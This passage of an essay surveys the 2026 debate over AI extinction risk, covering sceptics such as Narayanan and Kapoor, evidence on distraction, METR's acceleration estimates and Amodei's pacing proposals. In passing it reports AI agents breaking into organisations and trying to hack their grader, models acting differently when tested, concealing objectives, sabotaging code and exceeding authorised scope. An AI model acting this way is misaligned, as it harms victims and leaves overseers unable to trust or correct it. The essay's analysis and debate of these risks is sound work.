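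The fullest version of the argument comes partly from inside a model developer. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, wrote it with three academics in July 2023, two months after the head of Google DeepMind signed the statement on extinction. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, accept that a superintelligent system could in principle kill everyone. They argue that it would first have to pass several checkpoints at which people could intervene:

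- AI depends on people for electricity, chips and cables. It could do without us only if somebody had automated mining, shipping, chip-making and construction, and robotics advances much more slowly than software.
- An AI system could kill on a vast scale if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would have to build such weapons and hand over control. That would be alarming even with a stupid system.
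- It might manipulate people into acting for it. The best preparation is to deal with the manipulation that already occurs, most of it by human scammers using AI.

The list is useful because it replaces a vague fear with specific things to watch for. It offers less reassurance that anyone would stop at a checkpoint, because automating a port or a chip factory makes money and each step will look reasonable to the company taking it. Richards and colleagues also suppose that a superintelligence would see how much it needs people and preserve them, which is a confident forecast about a kind of mind that nobody has observed.

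They compare the demand to put extinction first with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If a harm is infinite, any probability above zero makes it outweigh everything else, so the calculation can justify anything. They say we don't reason this way about asteroids. A large one could drive us extinct, but governments spend little on the problem because an impact is so unlikely.

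A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made the case more bluntly, telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday while AI poses risks today. In reply, *Big bang, low bar* defends the basic risk-management principle that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. This principle doesn't depend on treating extinction as infinitely bad. It also explains why spending on asteroids is modest, since astronomers can count the large ones and calculate their paths. Nobody can do the same for AI, so comparing it to asteroids assumes that the probability of extinction is low, which is the point in dispute.

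Richards and colleagues would let research on extinction continue, but they oppose making it a global priority because attention is finite. In their view, work on present harms also helps prevent later ones, whereas rules written for a hypothetical superintelligence may get in the way of dealing with existing AI. For instance, a ban on publishing powerful models might make it harder for a runaway system to emerge, but it would also make models harder for outsiders to inspect and help a few companies keep their monopoly.

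### Less fear, and fewer restrictions

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist when he told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that regulating AI research would be counterproductive. He thought the debate about existential risk was premature until somebody could design a system that learned as well as a cat. LeCun has long maintained that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that intelligence does not create a wish to dominate. He compares AI to the jet engine. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make one safe, because nobody had built one, and engineers made jets reliable by building and improving them. Like others who want AI to develop faster, he also worries about monopoly, and he has accused some of the companies that issue warnings of wanting regulation that would shut out competitors.

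Restrictions on publishing model parameters would have hurt LeCun's employer at the time, Meta, which had published its own for years. He has since left to start a company that works on a different kind of AI. His argument still deserves an answer. The learning test is an odd threshold, since the models that broke into other organisations in 2026 did not need to learn like a cat to do it. The jet engine comparison is better than it first appears, but it doesn't favour light regulation, because an airliner may not carry passengers until a regulator has certified it, and regulators ground whole fleets after a crash.

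Executives who sell models to businesses have a more immediate complaint. In June 2023 Aidan Gomez, who runs one such company, Cohere, called it "an absurd use of our time" to spend all of it debating whether a superintelligence will wipe us out.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an essay of July 2026, adds that slowing AI could itself cost lives. It suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and argues that the claim then becomes much more plausible. A system that could design a deadly virus could also design a vaccine, perhaps one that works against every such virus. But both claims may be true, and the two cases differ because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to billions. The essay does support regulation, including testing and approval by independent experts for at least the more powerful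 systems. For developers, waiting for approval before each release might not be very different from the caution the essay rejects.

The best practical evidence for this camp came from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face could not use the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models to defend itself, because the Trump administration had made the companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. It used Chinese models instead. Frustration over this led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organisations, which promised to develop and share open security tools. Platformer regards the alliance mostly as lobbying against limits on open models, and Nvidia has an obvious interest because it sells the chips those models run on. Still, a restriction meant for attackers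 made it harder for a victim to defend itself, and builders who want their suppliers to block every dangerous request may one day need to make such a request themselves.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who began working together at Princeton, have given this camp its most developed theory, though they would not agree with everything the others say. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor a scientific breakthrough. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean trivial.

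They begin by arguing that a new technology goes through several stages, each at its own pace. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as the code editor with built-in AI that Narayanan cites in slides for a World Bank conference. People and organisations then decide to use the products, and finally the organisations change how they work to benefit from them. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but the last stage tends to take decades. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took about 40 years. Use spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because safety has to be shown first.

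Narayanan and Kapoor argued that even fast adoption can be shallow. They cited a 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but that use came to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of all working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique published in 2026, disputes what they infer from these numbers and suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The survey also predates most of today's agents, which can work unattended, so hours of human use may miss much of what agents do.

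Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption also leaves a gap on misuse, which they have had to fill separately. Slow adoption keeps a hospital from rushing into a bad system, but it does little to protect the hospital from a criminal, who needs no retraining programme or regulator's approval before using AI. They explain in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that slow diffusion supports their view of jobs, while their view of misuse rests on resilience.

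Narayanan and Kapoor next separate capability from power. Capability is what a system can do in a test, and power is its ability to change the world around it. A model might be brilliant at finance and still have no power over a company's bank account until somebody connects the two. People who fear superintelligence often assume that enough capability will bring power. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent this with familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and narrow permissions. They expect supervising AI to become a growing part of most jobs. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that many of the limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, outside the system. David C's advice for the retailer's refund tool applies the same idea to a single product.

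The distinction also shapes how they see loss of control. In a well-known story, a superintelligence told to make paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclips. They reply that no one would have given such a system that much power, because a system has to prove itself in small jobs before anyone trusts it with large ones. Long before that point, someone would have sent a simpler machine to buy paperclips as fast as possible, watched it run red lights or steal the paperclips, and switched it off.

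That is how sensible organisations behave, but PocketOS seems to have handed over such power without meaning to. The argument also assumes that good behaviour in small jobs predicts good behaviour in large ones. A system that could tell when people were testing it might pass every early trial. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem, and think such deliberate deception is among the most speculative risks.

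The last step concerns policy. Governments could try to keep dangerous AI in few hands, as they do with nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation and consider it brittle, because everything depends on a single chokepoint. Once someone copies a powerful model or trains another, the protection has gone. They prefer resilience, which spreads defences across society. Since a model often cannot tell a fraudulent email from honest marketing, they would put more effort into the email filters, browsers and banks that the fraud has to get past. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a reading group's summary, lists four kinds of resilience in the essay:

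| Kind of resilience | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Societal | Protecting democratic institutions and civil society |
| Groundwork for defence | Building up the technical skill and policy capacity that defenders need |
| Useful whatever happens | Measures that help however AI turns out |
| Specific to normal technology | Measures that make sense if people stay in control |

Resilience works best against harms that come as many small incidents, such as fraud, because defenders can learn from each one. It works less well against a single catastrophe that leaves no time to learn. In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that governments must invest heavily in resilience or they will be forced into extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. Some of their admirers overlook this warning, but anyone who cites them to oppose restrictions ought to support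 that investment too.

The theory leaves plenty of room for caution about other risks. Narayanan and Kapoor call for research on risks in actual use and systems to monitor them, and they put much of the responsibility on whoever connects a model to something important. As a legal review in Jotwell points out, their argument does not count against laws on harms that exist now, such as deepfakes, misinformation and damage to the environment. Whittaker might find Narayanan and Kapoor useful allies on these issues.

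### What the events of 2026 did to the theory

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not while labs develop it, which let them worry less about how fast capabilities grow. The break-ins of 2026 do not fit this view well. The models were still in internal testing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, and the victims had not chosen to deploy anything.

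The theory can still hold if a test with network access counts as deployment, and a better-sealed test environment is the sort of external limit that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But then a model developer needs to be careful well before it has a product to sell, and the pace of development matters more than the guide suggested. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, *At a glance*, runs to August 2026 and has no title about the break-ins.

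They have said more about whether AI could soon improve itself without people. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures showing that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Some readers took this as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better ones faster and faster. Narayanan disagreed. He wrote that handing a task to AI is not the same as automating it, and that automating tasks is several steps away from self-improvement. He pointed out that in programming, many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need programmers and ship software only moderately faster. He predicted that people will remain the bottleneck because much of their work falls between the tasks that anyone can specify.

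He was glad of the bottleneck, because it keeps people in control. He wrote that the balance "can break" under full self-improvement, with no person in the loop, and called this a better target for regulation than the computing power used to train a model. Although he is one of the best-known opponents of alarm, he would regulate the scenario that most worries Amodei. He thinks it is further off than Amodei does.

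Narayanan also seems to have narrowed his claim. The 2025 guide said the thesis held even if AI systems began to improve themselves. In the July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He told Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats were a valid worry and that he was glad people were studying them, but that bottlenecks would spread the effects over decades.

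The disagreement is smaller than the slogans suggest. In November 2026, the philosopher Dan Williams noted in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that each claim about imminent superintelligence combines a direction with a speed and a scale. As his title indicates, he thinks the direction is right. Someone who agrees but expects the change to take 30 years has less to fear from the next model than someone who expects it to take three, but neither can dismiss loss of control as fantasy.

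### Whether talk of extinction distracts anyone

Critics in both camps say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. A committee of Britain's House of Lords gave the same warning, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Most people who make the claim offer no evidence for it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks it into checkable parts. For example, the complaint that doom talk distracts by feeding hype and investment holds only if hype and investment have risen, doom talk caused the rise, and the rise reduced work on present harms. The second part looks doubtful, since ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear.

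*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether talk of extinction changes what the public worries about. The experiments ran between February and June 2024: one with 3,000 Americans, one with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and one with 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses before each experiment so that they could not choose them to suit the results. They assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human survival, its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

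The extinction headlines did have an effect. They raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The results were these:

| What participants rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
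|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
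| Impact if they happened | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, of which three or four would pass that test by luck alone, so they adjusted the p-values upwards. The only negative change in the table is also the largest of the seven, and it narrowly misses the threshold, so a critic could reasonably have asked for another test. The third experiment repeated the test with more participants, and the fall did not reappear. Throughout, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

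These results are strong evidence against the idea that worrying about extinction stops readers from worrying about bias. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, citing the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But participants read a few headlines once and answered soon afterwards, so the study shows little about the effect of years of news coverage. They also didn't have to choose between the dangers, since they could rate both a nine. Hoes drew a narrower conclusion in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

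A parliament can't give every bill high priority, and a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on two problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms harder to see.

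The evidence that fear of extinction distracts lawmakers from present harms is patchy. Three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 were on subjects connected with catastrophe. The organisers said that other bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation, which may be true, but they could be expected to defend their agenda. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same autumn, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the largest dangers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 as a barrier to innovation, so these protections against present harms were removed to speed up AI, not because of fear of extinction.

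The evidence on funding is similarly mixed. Loi and colleagues note that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. They also say that one of its fellowships placed a specialist with Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading work on AI policy. That is evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination. Funders of such work did not cut back when extinction became news in 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. These grants might have been larger without the competition, and two years of funding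 is too short a period to show what will happen over a decade.

Warning of extinction may not even be a very good way to get attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that such warnings have failed to mobilise the public for long. Concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Two of the four researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, so they were looking for messages that work and had little reason to favour any one of them.

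There is even less evidence about how product teams spend their time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* observes that companies' public statements show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. A furniture retailer hardly has to choose between immediate harms and extinction, because it has nobody working on extinction to move to the refund tool. A model developer does have to choose, since the same researchers could study how a chatbot manipulates lonely users today or how a later model might deceive its makers, though the two jobs overlap. Richards and colleagues, who oppose making extinction a priority, want more research into detecting manipulation that emerges without any engineer intending it.

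## The case for caution on long-run grounds

Some people at the model developers spend nearly all their time studying the risk of human extinction. Evan Hubinger leads alignment research at Anthropic, which means trying to make models pursue the aims their developers intend. In September 2026 he wrote publicly that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He did not think current models posed this threat.

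Practitioners who agree with him usually rely on some version of the argument below. Researchers have measured parts of it, while other parts extend a trend to systems that don't exist yet.

| Step in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Developers train models instead of designing them, so they can't specify a model's aims exactly or check them directly | Observed in today's models |
| Capability is rising fast | Measured, mostly on tasks that are easy to score |
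| AI does more and more of the work of improving AI | Measured roughly at one company; a runaway process is extrapolation |
| Nobody has shown how to control systems far more capable than people | True so far, but there is no such system to test a method on |
| Competition discourages any one company from waiting | Visible in company policy, though some companies have waited |

If every step holds, a company may build a system that nobody can correct before anyone has learned how to correct it.

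### Aims that nobody wrote down

An engineer can read the line of code that caps the retailer's refunds at £50, but there is no such line for a model's aims. The developer sets tasks, scores the model's attempts and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score depends on what the model does, so training cannot distinguish between two aims that lead to the same behaviour.

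Suppose a coding model earns a point whenever its program passes a set of tests. It might learn to write correct programs, or it might learn to get the tests passed by any available means. Its behavior would look the same in both cases until it found a way to tamper with the tests, which it would use only in the second case. Amodei points out that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also tried to hack into the program grading them.

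Developers test how a finished model behaves, but it may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* (Hindustan Times) reports that Anthropic called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" in the prospectus for its share sale. The company has also found models sabotaging code and manipulating information in controlled experiments. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Anthropic's models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that the company expects this may reduce its ability to measure alignment.

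This is the best-supported step, because researchers can watch it happen, but it doesn't show that future models will have dangerous aims. A model can miss its developer's intention in many harmless ways, such as writing replies that are too long. The worry depends on the later steps, in which the model has far more power and people have less chance to notice such failures.

### Models that help build models

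METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has published much of the evidence on how fast AI is improving. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) looked at publicly available models and concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Researchers learn little from a test once models can do nearly everything in it.

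Amodei's first reason for slowing down is faster progress, and his second is the Hugging Face attack. He believes AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, which people in the field call recursive self-improvement. In its full form, AI systems would design and train their own successors without human involvement.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside check on this claim. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including results from unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure, an index that combines scores from many tests, had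 risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The estimate depends a good deal on how it is calculated. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real progress, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

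METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. It gave very little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. An employee who finishes her code in an hour may still wait a week for an experiment to run.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. That is a fair reason, but it leaves everyone else relying on METR's judgement. It helps a little that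 METR's own team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

AI that doubles the speed of research is still far from building its own successor. METR learned that Anthropic's researchers mostly use models as assistants. If AI does half of a research project instantly and people take as long as before on the other half, the project goes twice as fast. If AI does 90 per cent, it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Even a small share of human work therefore limits the pace, which is why Narayanan finds such bottlenecks reassuring. But removing the last few per cent would speed up research enormously, so Amodei wants a way to slow it down in place before anyone does that.

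Nobody knows when those last tasks will be automated. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind several times. Thezvi, a blogger who expects the outcome to be very bad, calculates that full self-improvement may be less than a year away, but calls this a naive extrapolation.

### No tested method of control

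Hubinger also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and was not clearly on track to get one. This was his most worrying remark, but it was less widely repeated than his 10 per cent figure.

Part of the difficulty is that developers correct today's models by judging their output. The retailer's service manager can tell whether a reply about a sofa is right, but nobody can usefully rate a model's design for its successor if no expert can understand it. Researchers call the search for a way to supervise such work scalable oversight. Samuel Marks leads that research at Anthropic, and he too has said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* notes that he was writing in a personal capacity.

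A company that has AI systems check each other and do much of its safety research needs some independent reason to trust those systems. Anthropic already uses its models this way, and told investors that misaligned models could undermine the work. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes a related warning in the prospectus that models could pass flaws on to later models in ways that are hard to detect.

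Nobody has demonstrated a method for controlling superintelligence. The claim that existing methods will fail is an extrapolation, since there is no superintelligence to test them on. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei explains neither why he believes this nor how he would find out that he was wrong. The objection is fair, though people who are sure that control will fail have no experimental evidence either.

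A slowdown would help only if researchers could make good use of the time, and Amodei now thinks they could. He says that studying the weak models of 2023 for signs of deception was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment would greatly reduce the risk.

### Why nobody wants to wait alone

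Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Two rivals would each prefer that both wait rather than that both rush. But they both rush, because each does better by rushing whatever the other does. It wins the market if its rival waits and keeps its share if its rival rushes.

The gaps between companies are small enough to make this pressure real. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

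The comparison to a prisoner's dilemma is incomplete, because in that game each side would rush even if it knew the other was waiting. An executive who thinks a rushed system might kill him would prefer to wait if he could be sure his rivals were waiting too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and its players need proof that the others are waiting more than they need new incentives. This may be why Amodei's three-step plan of September starts with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's and can verify what it is doing. Coordination between companies in democratic countries comes second, and an agreement that includes China comes third.

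OpenAI soon promised to admit evaluators too. Thezvi doubts that either company is giving them the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. The later steps look harder. Amodei says some kinds of coordination face legal obstacles and need government support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The two governments have since agreed on a much smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

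### What the worried practitioners ask for

People who accept most of this argument still ask for very different things. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence.

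The signatories asked for rather little. They urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, according to the wording given in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for a slowdown if one ever becomes necessary. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, saying in a statement reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. A person who thought extinction very unlikely could have signed just to have the option of slowing down. The letter is good evidence that many people at the developers want that option, but weaker evidence that they fear extinction.

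Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, went much further. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior researchers expressed more fear in private than to the press. In his account, many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but believed they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly.

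Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving model capabilities. He agreed with Hubinger that today's models could not cause extinction, and thought the worst they could do was break into systems and perhaps damage infrastructure. His resignation was therefore a warning about the next few years rather than about current products. His report of private conversations is hard to check, although Hubinger and Marks supported the main point under their own names.

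Amodei's position is somewhere between Coxon's and the letter's. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) criticised "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, and complained that some people had called for extreme measures without evidence to justify them. By September he wanted the industry to slow down, though he still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears that a pause would let authoritarian states get ahead and leave people without cures for diseases.

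On 30 November he proposed five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out in detail, and they would apply only to companies with models at or near the frontier:

- Developers would have to assess risks before they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it, and would have to report serious incidents publicly.
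- Government agencies or approved outsiders would test and audit the models, and the authorities could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models above a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities could stop their training or release.

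Only the waiting period directly targets runaway self-improvement. It would give people time to study each generation before it started work on its successor.

### A probability with no measurement behind it

Hubinger's figure is more than 10 per cent within a decade. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. Loi and colleagues' objection applies to both figures. Nobody can measure the chance of something that has never happened, so both men are using percentages to report how worried they are.

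Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is sensible, but it makes a single figure harder to interpret. A 10 per cent chance might mean 2 per cent if companies are careful and 30 per cent if they race, and people who quote such figures seldom say which they expect.

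The case for slowing down depends more on the difference between those two numbers than on either of them. A year's delay that cut the chance from 10 per cent to 9 would be worth a great deal, while one that left a 50 per cent chance unchanged would achieve nothing. Nobody has measured this difference either. Amodei's belief that a year or two would help greatly is a judgement about how productive safety research would be, and it is probably the weakest part of his proposal.

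A government could partly avoid the problem by making rules that don't mention a probability of extinction. Amodei's last principle works this way. An official would need to establish what a model can do and whether its safeguards meet the standard for that level of capability, and evaluators can at least try to test both. Somebody would still have to decide how strict the standards should be, and people who disagree about extinction would disagree about that too.

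The objection is a good reason not to use these percentages as data in a calculation. But researchers can observe some steps of the argument, such as models detecting that they are being tested, and those steps don't depend on anyone's percentage.

### Whether the warnings sell something

Many people think the companies have other motives for their warnings. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit oneself. On this view, strict rules protect large companies from start-ups that can't bear the burden of complying. Others suspect that the warnings help to sell shares, since a product that could end the world would have to be powerful, and therefore valuable.

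Amodei's proposals only partly fit the first accusation. The furniture retailer, and nearly every start-up that rents a model, would be exempt. The proposals would apply to a new company trying to train a frontier model, so established developers could gain some protection. But the compulsory wait would most burden a company whose models already do much of its research, which is largely true of Anthropic.

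Anthropic's listing made the second accusation more plausible. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and Amodei published his five principles eleven days later. He also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by a programmer, points out that nobody outside the company had seen the November date. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, as a business risk, but after the listing the same delay was presented as evidence of responsible leadership.

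The prospectus is awkward evidence for either side. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that some people inside the company shared this concern. A company can be sued for leaving a risk out of such a document, so its lawyers have reason to include every risk they can think of, whether or not the company is sincerely worried about it. Still, the risk section is far longer than Meta's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words against 15,600. The section is also poor advertising. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), an investment analyst said the models' behaviour gave ordinary investors every reason to doubt the company's growth.

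Coxon is the hardest case for the marketing theory. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left after four months, when his shares would have started to become his after six. He therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. (He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He feared that it would do so as the pressure grew.)

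According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Within a week of restarting that run, it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. In late September it shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the new model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Altman also signalled that OpenAI would not go public while the safety risks were growing.

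Cancelling a flagship release while a rival is selling a new model costs a company money, and one that was only pretending to worry would be unlikely to do it. But the worry needn't be about extinction. A model that exceeds its authority is also a bad product, as PocketOS found, and the retailer wouldn't want one handling refunds. OpenAI also paused its training after a public embarrassment, when it would have been difficult to carry on as before.

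Anthropic's record is more mixed. It promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Critics can fairly call this a retreat under commercial pressure. It is also what we would expect from the argument about competition, and the fact that a company abandoned its own promise for that reason is a strong argument for rules that bind everyone.

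In the same months, Anthropic was holding back its Mythos model from general release. Amodei later wrote that the wait, from February to June, had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and two more models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, ten days before the listing. Strictly speaking, these releases are consistent with the essay, because Amodei never asked anyone to stop selling models. But the slowdown has so far required Anthropic to give up little that its customers would notice.

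Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and has recently paused the general release of new frontier models. For comparison, about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July had gone to safety.

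Anthropic's voluntary speed limit is weaker than the one Amodei wants in law. The company will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it to make future models more capable, and calls this an experiment. Safety and security research is exempt, and the company decides which research counts. Häggström (2026) is far more worried about extinction than Amodei, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* he finds the offer almost too feeble to discuss. He supposes that self-improvement might take six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

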